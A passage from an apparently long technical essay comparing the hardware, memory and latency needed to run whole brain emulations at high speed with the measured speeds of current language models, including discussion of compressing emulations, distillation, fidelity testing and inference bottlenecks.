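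Hanson applies the same trade-off to the cost of an emulation. If f is the speed of the circuits, the hardware rent per operation is a/f, because slow circuits do less work per hour. The energy and cooling per operation cost b × f. The total,

a/f + b × f

is lowest when the two parts are equal. This explains why Hanson expects emulations on reversible hardware to spend about as much on renting it as on energy and cooling.

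Slowing the circuits works well if the emulation can use more of them in parallel, but each step at a million times normal speed lasts only 0.1 nanoseconds. A transistor that normally switches in 1.5 picoseconds takes about 47 picoseconds at 3% of full speed, so it could switch only twice in a step. Reversible computing is therefore much better suited to emulations that run at moderate speeds, or to very large numbers of them.

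Nobody is close to building such hardware for any speed. The Open Philanthropy report estimates that a reversible floating-point operation would have to be about a billion times more energy-efficient than one on Nvidia's V100 processor to use less than kT ln 2. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, told Carlsmith that the necessary engineering would make today's best devices look like chiselled stone tablets. He considers the trade-off between speed and heat the biggest current challenge.

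### A planet-sized computer is slow

A "Jupiter brain" is a computer the size of a planet. One of Sandberg's three examples is a nearly solid sphere of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres. It could do far more computing than a small machine, but signals would take much longer to cross it. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* puts the largest radius at tc/2 for a machine that must stay synchronised, where t is the cycle time and c is the speed of light. At a radius of 6,000 kilometres, the cycle takes 0.04 seconds, so a single mind spread across the planet would run at roughly human speed. Fast minds could run on it only if each occupied one small region.

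Cooling is also harder in a bigger machine, because volume grows faster than surface area. In a mailing-list message titled *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, Bradbury (1999) called Jupiter brains an obsolete idea, arguing that a solid computer of that size would waste most of its energy pumping coolant through itself. Sandberg's later calculations partly support this, since he concludes that planet-sized computers would have to be reversible or consist mostly of passive storage.

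### Why memory has to be next to the arithmetic

At the density of Drexler's carbon chains, the emulation's 3.5 petabytes would fit in a cube less than 0.2 millimetres on a side. This is a very poor guide to the size of the machine, because at a million times normal speed the emulation moves about 1.1 × 10²² bytes per second between memory and arithmetic circuits. Moving a bit along a wire on a present chip takes roughly 0.1 picojoules per millimetre. The table uses that figure and assumes that signals travel at half the speed of light.

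| Distance from memory to arithmetic | Time to fetch a value, in brain time | Power used to move the data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 centimetres | 1.3 milliseconds | 880 gigawatts |
| 1 millimetre | 13 microseconds | 9 gigawatts |
| 10 micrometres | 0.13 microseconds | 90 megawatts |

Fetching one value from memory 10 centimetres away takes as long as 13 simulation steps. Even over 10 micrometres, moving the data takes more than four times the power that a machine as efficient as a brain would use in total. A million-fold emulation would probably have to use each synapse's strength where it is stored, as a brain does.

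Spikes still have to travel long distances, and the shape of the wiring affects how much power they use. At one spike per neuron per second of brain time, the emulation sends 8.6 × 10¹⁶ spikes per outside second. If each message has 37 bits and travels 10 centimetres, sending one copy of every spike uses about 32 megawatts. Sending a separate copy to each of 2,000 targets uses 64 gigawatts. So a message should travel most of the way as one copy and split near its targets, as an axon does.

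Dense storage also needs many devices to read and write it. If each device could handle a billion bits per second, the emulation's traffic would keep 88 trillion of them busy, one for every 320 bits stored. In the 2.3-litre machine, each device would have a cube of space about 3 micrometres on a side, which would also have to hold its share of the arithmetic circuits, wiring and cooling channels. The stored bits would take up only a few billionths of the machine's volume.

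## Compression experiments: whether a person's mind could run as a smaller program

A transcoded mind would drop the neuron-by-neuron simulation and run as a program that needs less arithmetic, and therefore less power, cooling and wiring. Nobody has made one, and there is no human emulation to make one from. The three main ideas for making one are to delete weak synapses, to replace neurons with trained networks, and to train a new network on the emulation's behaviour (distillation).

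### How small the program would have to be

At a million times normal speed, the event-driven emulation needs 6 × 10²³ FLOP/s. A data centre with 100,000 H100s, the size of xAI's Colossus as Zanichelli and colleagues counted it, can do about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second on the scattered arithmetic of a brain simulation. To fit, the program would have to cut its arithmetic by a factor of

6 × 10²³ ÷ (1.3 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 46,000

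A program built from large, dense blocks of numbers, like a language model, could use the tensor cores and would get about 10²⁰ operations a second from the same machines. The table also includes a centre ten times larger and assumes that every processor runs at full speed.

| Data centre | Circuits used | Compression needed | FLOP/s left at normal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | Ordinary | 46,000 times | 1.3 × 10¹³ |
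| 100,000 H100s | Tensor cores | 6,000 times | 10¹⁴ |
| A million H100s | Ordinary | 4,600 times | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| A million H100s | Tensor cores | 600 times | 10¹⁵ |

The last row equals Carlsmith's central estimate for matching the brain's performance, so on his figures a compression of 600 times is plausible for a program that does what brains do. This doesn't show that a program that small could also be a particular person. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s it could do less than one operation per synapse per second, so it couldn't keep track of individual synapses.

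Even then, network delays would make the data centre respond too slowly, since a microsecond is a second for such a mind. Without much faster links, the program would have to fit on one processor or a few neighbouring ones. A single H100 using its tensor cores could give it a billion operations for each second the mind experiences, or one operation per neuron every 86 of those seconds. To run on that chip, the program would have to be compressed 600 million times.

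### Deleting weak synapses

Synapse strengths have a heavy-tailed distribution, with many weak synapses and a few very strong ones. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* suggests deleting the weakest 50 to 90%, which would reduce the memory needed by a factor of 2 to 10, though nobody has tested this.

The two ends of that range are very different. Suppose the natural logarithms of the strengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ. The weakest fraction q of the synapses then holds a share of the total strength equal to

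Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − σ)

where Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If σ is 1, the weakest half of the synapses holds 16% of the total strength, but the weakest 90% holds 61%. Halving the memory would therefore remove a modest part of each neuron's input, while a tenfold saving would remove most of it. Scaling up the surviving synapses could restore the total, but not the pattern of which inputs matter.

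Engineers who prune artificial networks usually retrain the remaining connections to repair the damage. An emulation could similarly be retrained to match its own activity before pruning. But weak synapses may hold memories that the person rarely uses, and retraining on ordinary activity wouldn't restore them. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, similarly warn that if software overlooks synapses in a brain scan, the emulation's memories could be erased or distorted, much as in amnesia.

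Pruning also does little for speed. Deleting nine out of ten synapses would cut the event-driven emulation's total arithmetic by only about 5%, because synapses account for so little of it.

### Replacing neurons with trained networks

Since neurons account for most of the remaining arithmetic, replacing each one with a model that needs less computing could help more. *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2021) tested how complex such a model has to be. The researchers took a detailed simulation of a large neuron from rat cortex, fed random spikes into its synapses, and trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when it would fire. Matching the simulation accurately took a network with five to eight layers. When they removed NMDA receptors from the simulation, a single hidden layer was enough. These receptors let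 nearby inputs on the same branch strengthen each other's effect, so much of the complexity came from computation in the branches.

The deep network had millions of weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Two years later, in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) matched the same simulated neuron with fewer than 10,000 weights. Their model keeps a small set of slowly fading memory values, so it doesn't need to look back over a long stretch of input at every step.

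The next table gives rough estimates of the computing needed, assuming ten million weights for the deep network, 10,000 for the later one, two operations per weight and one step per millisecond.

| Model of one neuron | Operations per simulated second | For 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of compartments (mouse cortex run) | 26 billion | 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s |
| Deep network | 20 billion | 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s |
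| Leaky memory network | 20 million | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |
| Five compartments | 3.45 million | 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |

So the deep network would need almost as much arithmetic as the mouse run's neurons, and thousands of times as much as the five-compartment neuron. The smaller network needs less than a thousandth of the arithmetic of the mouse run's neurons, but still about six times as much as five compartments. Networks like these could make it practical to simulate realistic branches, but they don't bring the emulation below the 6 × 10²³ FLOP/s that it already needs with simpler neurons.

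Both networks also imitate a simulation with fixed synapses, so neither shows that such a network can learn as a living neuron does. Linssen and Koene describe a more conventional approach, in which software merges thousands of compartments into fewer. The error grows gradually as the number of compartments falls, and there is no established rule for when to stop merging.

Larger savings would have to come from replacing whole groups of neurons with smaller programs that reproduce only the spikes leaving each group. With five compartments per neuron, simulating a group of 1,000 neurons and their 2 million synapses takes about 3.7 billion operations per simulated second. To use 100 times fewer operations, a replacement program that takes one-millisecond steps and uses every weight at each step could have only about 18,000 weights. At 16 bits each, those weights hold about 290,000 bits, while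 the strengths of the original synapses take 10 million bits at 5 bits each. The replacement would therefore have to discard about 97% of that information, unless it stored many more weights and used only a few at a time.

*Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads* proposes training a separate network for each region of the brain (AUNN is the name of the network design). Each network would learn to predict recordings from its own region and pass summaries to the others, and together they would have to reproduce brain-wide measurements such as EEG, the electrical activity at the scalp. Researchers could replace a network with a more realistic simulation once they had one. The proposal has not been tested, and the paper describes its own account of how to train on the brain-wide measurements as "furiously handwaving". Existing data are also a problem, according to the paper, because they rarely come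 from the same animal. The single-neuron recordings may come from one mouse, the EEG from a second and the wiring from a third.

### How much a person remembers

The best argument for expecting much stronger compression is that people seem to remember and do very little compared with what their brains could store. In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer (not Rolf Landauer, the physicist the heat limit is named after) estimated how much information an adult's long-term memory holds. He used measured rates at which people gain and lose memories, and worked out how much information people need for tasks they do from memory. His estimates were around 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes, which is about 0.7 bits for each waking second of a 70-year life.

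Researchers can convert memory test results to bits by counting the alternatives that a person rules out. For example, a person who studies 1,000 photographs and can later pick each one out of a set of eight has shown 3 bits of memory per photograph, or 3,000 bits in all. The result depends on the test, because if the person could have picked each photograph out of a set of 64, which takes 6 bits, the test measured only half of what they remembered.

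*How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* favours this approach over counting synapses, because the brain is highly redundant and a synapse doesn't necessarily add to memory capacity. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* gives an upper bound by counting synapses: about 10¹⁴ synapses times 5 bits, or 500,000 times Landauer's figure.

Landauer speculated that people can retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because their "hardware" capacity is so much larger than what they store. If he was right, a program that discarded nearly all of the synaptic data and had room for only the 125 megabytes might contain the facts but be much worse at using them. The title of his follow-up paper, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988), is a good reason not to treat the figure as the size of a mind.

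### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second. They count only the differences that matter to the task. An advanced typist produces two words a second, with five characters to a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives

2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second

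How hard the typist strikes the keys doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

Finger speed doesn't seem to be what limits how fast people process information. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors memorise a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and one record holder inspected it for about 5.5 seconds, so he took in roughly 12 bits a second.

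| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 5 |
| Playing Tetris at a high level | 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |

These figures vary by a factor of ten, but all are far below the billion or so bits a second that the eyes take in. At 10 bits a second, everything a person does while awake over 70 years comes to about 1.8 gigabytes. At a million times normal speed, a mind would produce 10 million bits a second, less than many home internet connections carry.

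### Little output can take a lot of computing

A process with a low rate of output can still need a lot of computing. A program that checks whether a very long number is prime outputs one bit, "yes" or "no", however many steps it takes. A chess program choosing among 32 legal moves may examine millions of positions before it outputs its choice, which is at most 5 bits.

The same is true inside the brain. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits a second, as much as the whole person, and they say that no one has explained why the brain needs billions of neurons to produce so little output. *The restless brain*, which puts conscious awareness at 100 bits a second or less, reports that fewer than 10% of the synapses at two early stages of vision carry signals from the eyes. We can learn little about the rest of this activity by measuring what enters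 and leaves the brain.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, attributes part of the gap to what the 10-bit figure leaves out. Someone turning a Rubik's cube makes only a few choices a second, but each turn also takes grip control, muscle coordination and corrections by touch. A short sentence can convey a lot because speaker and listener already share a language and a history. A copy of a person would need this background knowledge too, even though little of it appears in any one sentence. Jiang also says it is still an empirical question whether people have a faster inner stream of plans or meanings that never reaches behaviour.

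There is still some reason to expect compression. If many different patterns of neural activity lead to the same action, a program may not need to distinguish them. Some neurons may also exist only to average out the noise of unreliable synapses, and a digital program wouldn't have that noise. But nobody knows whether compression would reduce the computing needed by a factor of 2 or 10,000.

### Distilling an emulation

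Engineers could test whether a mind can run as a smaller program by using distillation, in which a smaller "student" program is trained to reproduce examples produced by a large "teacher". This can work well for language models. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared largely with its reasoning model R1. A student with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1, which has 671 billion. However, R1 uses only about 37 billion parameters for each piece of text it produces, so the student needs about 21 times less memory but nearly as much arithmetic. Running a mind very fast would require a large reduction in arithmetic more than in memory.

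A student model can also seem better than it is. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first thought the models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but closer tests showed that the models had mostly learned its style and had improved little on tasks the training examples didn't cover. A student trained on a person's conversations might likewise sound like that person but lack most of their memories.

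With an emulation, engineers could also train on the activity inside the brain. If 86 billion neurons each fire once a second, and each spike carries about 2 bits, as Zheng and Meister estimate, the brain produces some 1.7 × 10¹¹ bits a second, 17 billion times more than its behaviour does. Much of that is surely redundant, but the difference is still large enough to matter. At 10 bits a second, extracting even Landauer's 10⁹ bits from behaviour would take at least three years. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* expects distillation to be fairly quick and cheap if the brain divides cleanly into regions whose spikes can serve as training data, and much more expensive if only behaviour is available.

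The post's author thinks that the next few seconds of a person's behaviour could probably be distilled at a reasonable cost, but is much less confident about months or years. Short examples are easy to collect, because many copies of the emulation can start from the same saved state and answer different questions. In the post's central case, the emulation costs $40,000 an hour and runs at up to five times normal speed. At that speed, a million ten-second examples would cost about $22 million. One example of how the person changes over ten years would cost about $700 million and take two years to produce, and adding machines wouldn't shorten that time.

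A few seconds of behaviour also depends on less of the brain's biology. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a written discussion whose participants include Sandberg, one speaker argues that people react too quickly for chemicals to diffuse far inside a neuron, so fast thinking must depend on electrical activity in cell membranes and on signals crossing synapses. Over months, slower processes determine what a person remembers and believes. According to the LessWrong post, sleep, stress, hormones and drugs all affect long-term learning. A student trained only on short examples would have little chance to learn these effects.

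Producing the long examples also raises an ethical problem, because it would mean running an emulated person through years of experience, possibly many times, to generate training data.

### Whether the copy is the same person

People already disagree about whether a full emulation would be the person whose brain was scanned. A transcoded mind raises a further doubt, because it lacks the internal causes that distinguish an emulation from an imitation.

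*Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads* argues that a general model of the human brain plus a small personal file could be enough to emulate a person. Human brains follow almost the same genetic plan and learn about the same world, so most of what they contain is shared. Identity also survives large changes in most of the brain, though damage to some regions, such as the prefrontal cortex, can alter it severely. The proposal suggests that a person's individuality may amount to "a few megabytes of personal history" and a few million letters of DNA. The few megabytes are a guess, though, and well below Landauer's estimate of 125 megabytes.

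Linssen and Koene, by contrast, want an emulation to work by the same principles as the brain, partly because such models should cope better with situations outside their training data. In their comparison, a statistical model based on recent temperatures may predict tomorrow's weather as well as a simulation of the atmosphere does, but the simulation should do better in unfamiliar conditions. They also point out that small biological differences can matter. For example, a common variant of the COMT gene is associated with better working memory. Leaving out seemingly minor details could therefore change someone's abilities or personality without making the program fail.

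People who think a person consists of memories, character and dispositions could accept a sufficiently accurate transcoded mind, while those who think the brain's own causal processes are essential, perhaps because consciousness depends on them, could reject it however well it behaved. Experiments can test the copy's accuracy but can't settle that disagreement.

### How to test a copy

Linssen and Koene define fidelity as how closely a model's characteristics match those of the original, and they propose two groups of tests for it. The first compares neural activity, using measures such as firing rates, the intervals between spikes, and correlations between neurons. These tests can catch errors caused by the software, such as neurons firing together only because the simulation's time steps are too long. The second group uses standard psychological tests of memory, attention, language, planning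 and movement, along with questions about personal memories and areas of expertise. The copy should match the original's scores, so a copy of someone with dyslexia should also have dyslexia.

Testers can't apply most of the neural tests to a transcoded mind, because it may have no neurons to compare. If a stand-in replaces only one group of neurons, they could still compare the spikes that leave the group. For a distilled mind, they would have to rely mainly on behaviour.

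Researchers would have the advantage of being able to test the smaller program against the full emulation. They could start both from matching states, give them the same experiences and compare what they do. Two runs of the emulation might also diverge if its synapses behave randomly, so the test should be whether the smaller program differs from the emulation more than two runs of the emulation differ from each other.

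Testers can check memories by sampling. If a copy has lost 1% of its memories at random, 300 questions about randomly chosen memories have a

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

chance of finding at least one gap, provided that none of the questions appeared in the training data. Sampling works less well for losses that matter only in rare situations. At 10 bits a second, eight hours of testing reveals at most 288,000 bits about a person, or about 0.03% of Landauer's estimate.

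One participant in the discussion of the uploading proposal worries that researchers will keep adjusting parameters until a wrong model fits the data. Another suggests testing whether an uploaded worm remembers where it learned to look for food before the scan. This would be a strong test because a generic worm model could pass it only by luck. Linssen and Koene say that a comprehensive set of tests would be necessary but not sufficient. They also suggest running the first tests soon after uploading, since the experience of being uploaded may change someone's personality and goals.

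Slow changes would be the hardest to check. The scan destroys the original brain, so only the full emulation could show how the person would have developed. A transcoded mind running a million times faster than life would experience a thousand years in about nine hours, but an emulation running at five times normal speed would need 200 years to cover the same period.

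## Deployed AI systems: how small and fast native AI already is

A native AI doesn't have to preserve anyone's memories or wiring, so its designers can leave out whatever doesn't help it do its job. Language models, the best-measured example, already write much faster than people speak and need far less computing than an emulation would.

### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English word averages about one and a third tokens. The model's weights are arranged in layers, and large models often have around 100. To produce a token, the computer converts the text so far into lists of numbers, multiplies them by the first layer's weights, passes the results to the second layer, and continues to the last. The last layer's output gives a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and starts again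 at the first layer.

Each layer needs the previous layer's results, and each token depends on the tokens before it, so the work has to happen in order. Most chips also keep the weights in separate memory and have to read them again for every token.

Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model from August 2026, has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion per token. At 4 bits per weight, those 49 billion take up about 25 gigabytes and the whole model takes up 800 gigabytes, compared with 3.5 petabytes for the event-driven emulation.

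### How fast current models write

The speeds below come from independent tests and from the companies that sell the hardware. Artificial Analysis' *All Releases* gives measured speeds for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at their highest effort settings. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026), a post published by Cerebras, gives a speed for another OpenAI model on Cerebras's own chips.

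The highest speed is for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model with 8 billion weights, on a chip from the start-up Taalas. Taalas measured this speed itself, and Bajic announced the chip for the company in *The path to ubiquitous AI*. *Taalas HC1*, a post by a contractor for the company, gives speeds for the same model on chips from Cerebras and Groq. The last column compares each speed with a fairly quick speaking rate of 4 tokens a second, or about 180 words a minute.

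| Model | Tokens per second | Source of the figure | Multiple of speaking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 52 | Independent test | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79 | Independent test | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on Groq | About 600 | Taalas contractor | 150 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras | Up to 750 | Cerebras | 190 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on Cerebras | About 2,000 | Taalas contractor | 500 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on Taalas | 17,000 | Taalas | 4,250 |

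People read English at roughly 240 words a minute, or about 5 tokens a second, so even GPT-6 Astra writes about ten times faster than most people read.

A token is a poor unit of thought, though. A small model and a large one may both produce the token "the", but the large one does far more arithmetic to choose it. Models also differ in how much they write before they finish a task. On a test of professional work, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Opus 5, although Astra scored somewhat lower than Sol. And people do plenty of thinking they never put into words. The time a system takes to finish a task to a given standard would be a better measure of its speed.

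### An illustration at a million times speaking rate

Suppose a language model has 20 gigabytes of active weights in 100 layers, and has to run a million times faster than someone speaking at 4 tokens a second. It must then produce 4 million tokens a second. If it reads all the active weights for each token, it needs

20 gigabytes × 4 million = 80 petabytes per second

of memory bandwidth. Each token has to be ready in 250 nanoseconds, which leaves 2.5 nanoseconds per layer. At 4 bits per weight, the model has 40 billion active weights, and each takes about two operations per token. The table compares this invented model with the event-driven emulation at a million times normal speed.

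| | Language model | Emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 6 × 10²³ FLOP/s |
| Memory traffic | 8 × 10¹⁶ bytes per second | 1.1 × 10²² bytes per second |
| Time for each sequential step | 2.5 nanoseconds | 0.1 nanoseconds |

The emulation needs about 140,000 times as much memory traffic as the language model and about 2 million times as much arithmetic. About 24,000 H100s have enough memory bandwidth to run the language model, and a few hundred can do the arithmetic if they can use their tensor cores. A machine of about 24,000 H100s would be much smaller than the largest existing AI data centres.

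But it wouldn't work, because 2.5 nanoseconds is only four or five clock cycles on an H100. One read from an A100's nearest cache uses up the time available for about 12 layers, and a one-microsecond network hop uses up the time available for four tokens. The language model needs far less hardware than the emulation but has the same latency problem.

### Why more processors stop helping

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, calculated how fast language models can run on Nvidia's processors. In his simplest version, the time per token is the time spent exchanging results between processors plus the time spent reading weights or doing arithmetic, whichever is longer. If N processors share every layer, and arithmetic isn't the bottleneck, the time is

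layers × 4 × 2 microseconds × (√N − 1) + size of weights ÷ (N × bandwidth)

The 4 is the number of matrix multiplications that must run in sequence in each layer, each followed by an exchange. Adding processors reduces the second part of the formula but increases the first. The table applies the formula to Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers and 16 gigabytes of weights at 16 bits each.

| H100s | Reading weights | Exchanging results | Tokens per second |
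|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 milliseconds | None | About 200 |
| 11 | 0.44 milliseconds | 0.59 milliseconds | About 970 |
| 100 | 0.05 milliseconds | 2.3 milliseconds | About 430 |

This model runs fastest on 11 processors. On 100 it runs at less than half that speed, so an operator can't make it faster by paying for more than 11.

Erdil's fuller version uses more realistic delays of about 4 microseconds to start each calculation on an H100 and at least 6.8 microseconds to start each exchange. With four of each per layer, a layer takes over 43 microseconds before any weights are read, about 17,000 times longer than the illustration allows. This version gives top speeds of 106 to 215 tokens a second for five larger models.

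This is why speed does not rise in proportion to memory bandwidth. A Groq chip has up to 80 terabytes per second of bandwidth, about 24 times as much as an H100, but in the data Erdil used, Groq was only two to three times faster than the best service running on Nvidia chips. Erdil also estimates that each new generation of Nvidia processors raises speed by about 25% at a fixed cost per token. At that rate, going from 100 tokens a second to 4 million would take about 47 generations.

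Shrinking the model also has a limited effect on speed. Erdil found that speed rises roughly with the inverse square root of the number of weights, so a model with a hundredth of the weights runs about ten times faster. By this rule, Llama 3 8B running at 400 tokens a second would have to shrink from 8 billion weights to 80 weights to reach 4 million tokens a second. The rule surely fails long before then, but it shows that a million-fold speedup would need a different kind of hardware or a different way of generating text.

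### Writing several tokens per pass

Speculative decoding reduces the delay of generating tokens one at a time by guessing ahead. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The program keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one that the large model rejects, replaces that token and continues from there. The acceptance rule ensures that any given text is as likely as if the large model had generated it alone.

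If the large model accepts each drafted token with a probability of 80%, a pass yields at most

1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 tokens

on average, however long the draft is. The small model also takes time to write the draft. Erdil estimates that the method can roughly halve the time per token in practice.

Other models produce a whole block of text at once and refine it over several passes. If the model in the illustration could write 1,000 tokens this way in 50 passes, it would have 50 nanoseconds per layer instead of 2.5, and its memory traffic would fall from 80 petabytes per second to 4. It would do more arithmetic, because each token would go through the layers 50 times.

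Processing a prompt is easier to speed up than generating a reply, because all the prompt's tokens are known in advance and can go through each layer together. Investing News Network's *Cerebras and NVIDIA Collaborate to Accelerate Agentic Inference* describes a system in which Nvidia processors handle the prompt and Cerebras chips generate the reply.

### Building the weights into the chip

Taalas built the weights into the circuits of its HC1 chip. Each weight is stored where the chip uses it, as in a synapse, so the chip doesn't have to read weights from separate memory.

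At 17,000 tokens a second, each of Llama's 32 layers takes about 1.8 microseconds. The chip uses 3 to 6 bits per weight, so the model takes up 3 to 6 gigabytes. To match the chip's speed, an ordinary processor would need 50 to 100 terabytes per second of bandwidth, the combined bandwidth of 15 to 31 H100s. The chip would still have to run about 235 times faster to reach 4 million tokens a second.

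Bajic acknowledges that using so few bits makes the model's answers somewhat worse, and *Taalas HC1* reports that the effect is clear. He says the next generation will use a standard 4-bit format and run a much larger, leading model. That will be a harder test, because signals would have to travel between many chips. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has 200 times as many weights as Llama 3.1 8B, so it would fill about 200 chips at HC1's density. If each token required 100 crossings between chips, and each crossing took 16 nanoseconds, as in the links planned for BrainScaleS, the crossings alone would limit the model to 625,000 tokens a second.

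The other drawback is that a new model needs a new chip. Users can still adjust the built-in model with low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights (CNX Software, *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator*, 2026). Replacing the model takes about two months, according to the Russian news report *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026). According to the same report, the chipmaker AMD has bought Taalas for up to $2.9 billion and plans to use its technology alongside ordinary graphics processors. AMD has not yet said which products will include it.

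### The argument about clock speeds

Erdil's earlier post, *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, made a simpler version of his latency argument. An A100 needs about 4.5 microseconds to do any matrix multiplication at all, and about 100 microseconds to do one efficiently. A model with 100 layers and two such multiplications in sequence per layer therefore takes

100 × 2 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds

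per token, or 50 tokens a second. The chip's clock ticks over a billion times a second, but that says very little about how fast the model writes.

Erdil also compares total arithmetic, taking the brain's capacity to be 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the same as Carlsmith's central estimate, and a language model's work to be 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations per token. Hardware with that capacity could run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second, and Erdil concludes that models don't think faster than people in any meaningful sense. That is too strong as a claim about finishing tasks, because someone waiting for a page of text cares how soon it arrives, and a model that needs less arithmetic to write an equally good page has an advantage.

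A commenter who works on chips for running AI models replied that dedicated hardware could be one to two million times faster than a brain. Every weight would have its own multiplier, as every connection in a brain has its own synapse. The commenter calculated that an H100 has the equivalent of 563,818 multipliers, so a model with 175 billion weights would need 310,384 times as much silicon. The true multiple is probably about twice that, because the calculation seems to use a speed that an H100 reaches only when it can skip half of the multiplications.

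A reply objected that a single chip with 10¹⁵ multipliers would cover about two square kilometres, and that the time light takes to cross it would limit its clock to about 300,000 ticks a second. The commenter answered that engineers would instead spread the multipliers over perhaps 10,000 chips joined by optical links, with each group of chips computing one layer.

That answers the objection to a single clock, but the speed estimate still looks optimistic. The commenter allowed ten clock ticks per layer and compared a 187-layer network with a person who takes about 300 milliseconds to react. Running a million times faster than the person would require a 6.25-gigahertz clock, but an H100 runs at about 1.75 gigahertz. At that speed, the same design would be about 280,000 times faster than the person.

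Ten ticks also leaves little time for the arithmetic. Each output of a matrix multiplication is the sum of thousands of products, and adding 12,000 numbers in pairs takes 14 rounds, even if all the additions in a round happen at once. A layer with four multiplications in sequence therefore needs 56 rounds. If each round took one tick at 1.75 gigahertz, a 100-layer model would produce about 310,000 tokens a second, or 78,000 times a speaking rate. That is about 13 times too slow for a millionfold speedup, even before counting the time signals take to travel between chips. This estimate is rough, because designers could fit more than one round into a tick.

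The commenter didn't expect anyone to build such a machine, because slower systems that share hardware do far more work with the same silicon and power.

### Smaller models with the same scores

The language models needed to reach a given test score have been getting smaller. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, the smallest model that scored above 60% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, was Google's PaLM in 2022, with 540 billion weights. By 2024 it was Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion, or 142 times fewer. The minimum size therefore halved about every three and a half months on average.

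Xiao, Cai and colleagues found nearly the same rate in *Densing Law of LLMs* (2025), which compared dozens of open models on several tests. Both results depend on benchmarks, and developers can train a small model to do well on benchmark-style questions. A small model can also store fewer facts, though Phi-3-mini at 4 bits per weight takes up 1.9 gigabytes, 15 times Thomas Landauer's estimate of what a person remembers.

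The best models haven't become small, because developers mostly use efficiency gains to make them more capable. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has three times as many weights as PaLM but uses only about a tenth as many for each token. For a fast machine, this fall in active weights matters more than the rise in total weights, since it reduces both arithmetic and memory traffic. Latency improves less, because a model 142 times smaller runs only about 12 times faster under Erdil's square-root rule.

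Nobody knows how far the halving can go, but it can't continue for long from 3.8 billion weights. Ten more halvings would leave fewer than 4 million, which seems far too few to answer exam questions in 57 subjects.

### What these models can do, and for how long

Comparing a language model's speed with a person's makes sense only for tasks the model can do about as well as the person. Current models can match many skilled people at writing fluent prose, answering difficult exam questions and writing working computer programs, and they do these tasks faster.

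They are less dependable on longer professional tasks. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 69% on a test of business workflows. On a test of reasoning about professional documents, it met every requirement in 31% of its attempts, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A person would also miss some requirements, so these figures don't directly measure how far the models are from human performance.

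Machine-learning systems that match people at a text task can usually do it much faster. A comment on Erdil's post suggested that this is true of every task, but Erdil gave the example of chess programs in 1997, which on an ordinary computer could match the best human players only if they had far more time. Language models could also be slow if they need very long chains of reasoning to match an expert.

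In early 2024 the commenter on dedicated hardware thought extra speed would be useless, because a model would go badly wrong within a few minutes. That is out of date, since models now get through tasks with dozens of turns. But errors still matter more as tasks get longer. Suppose a model completes half of the tasks that take a person ten hours, and is equally likely to fail at any point. It would then go about 14 hours between fatal mistakes, on average. Its chance of getting through a working year of 2,000 hours would be

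(1/2)²⁰⁰ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁶¹

A mind running at a million times human speed would make its first fatal mistake after about a twentieth of a second if it never corrected its mistakes. This assumption is too harsh, because people and models both notice and correct some of theirs. But a fast mind needs to be very good at this, or its speed will mostly make it produce errors sooner.

### What it would cost to keep learning

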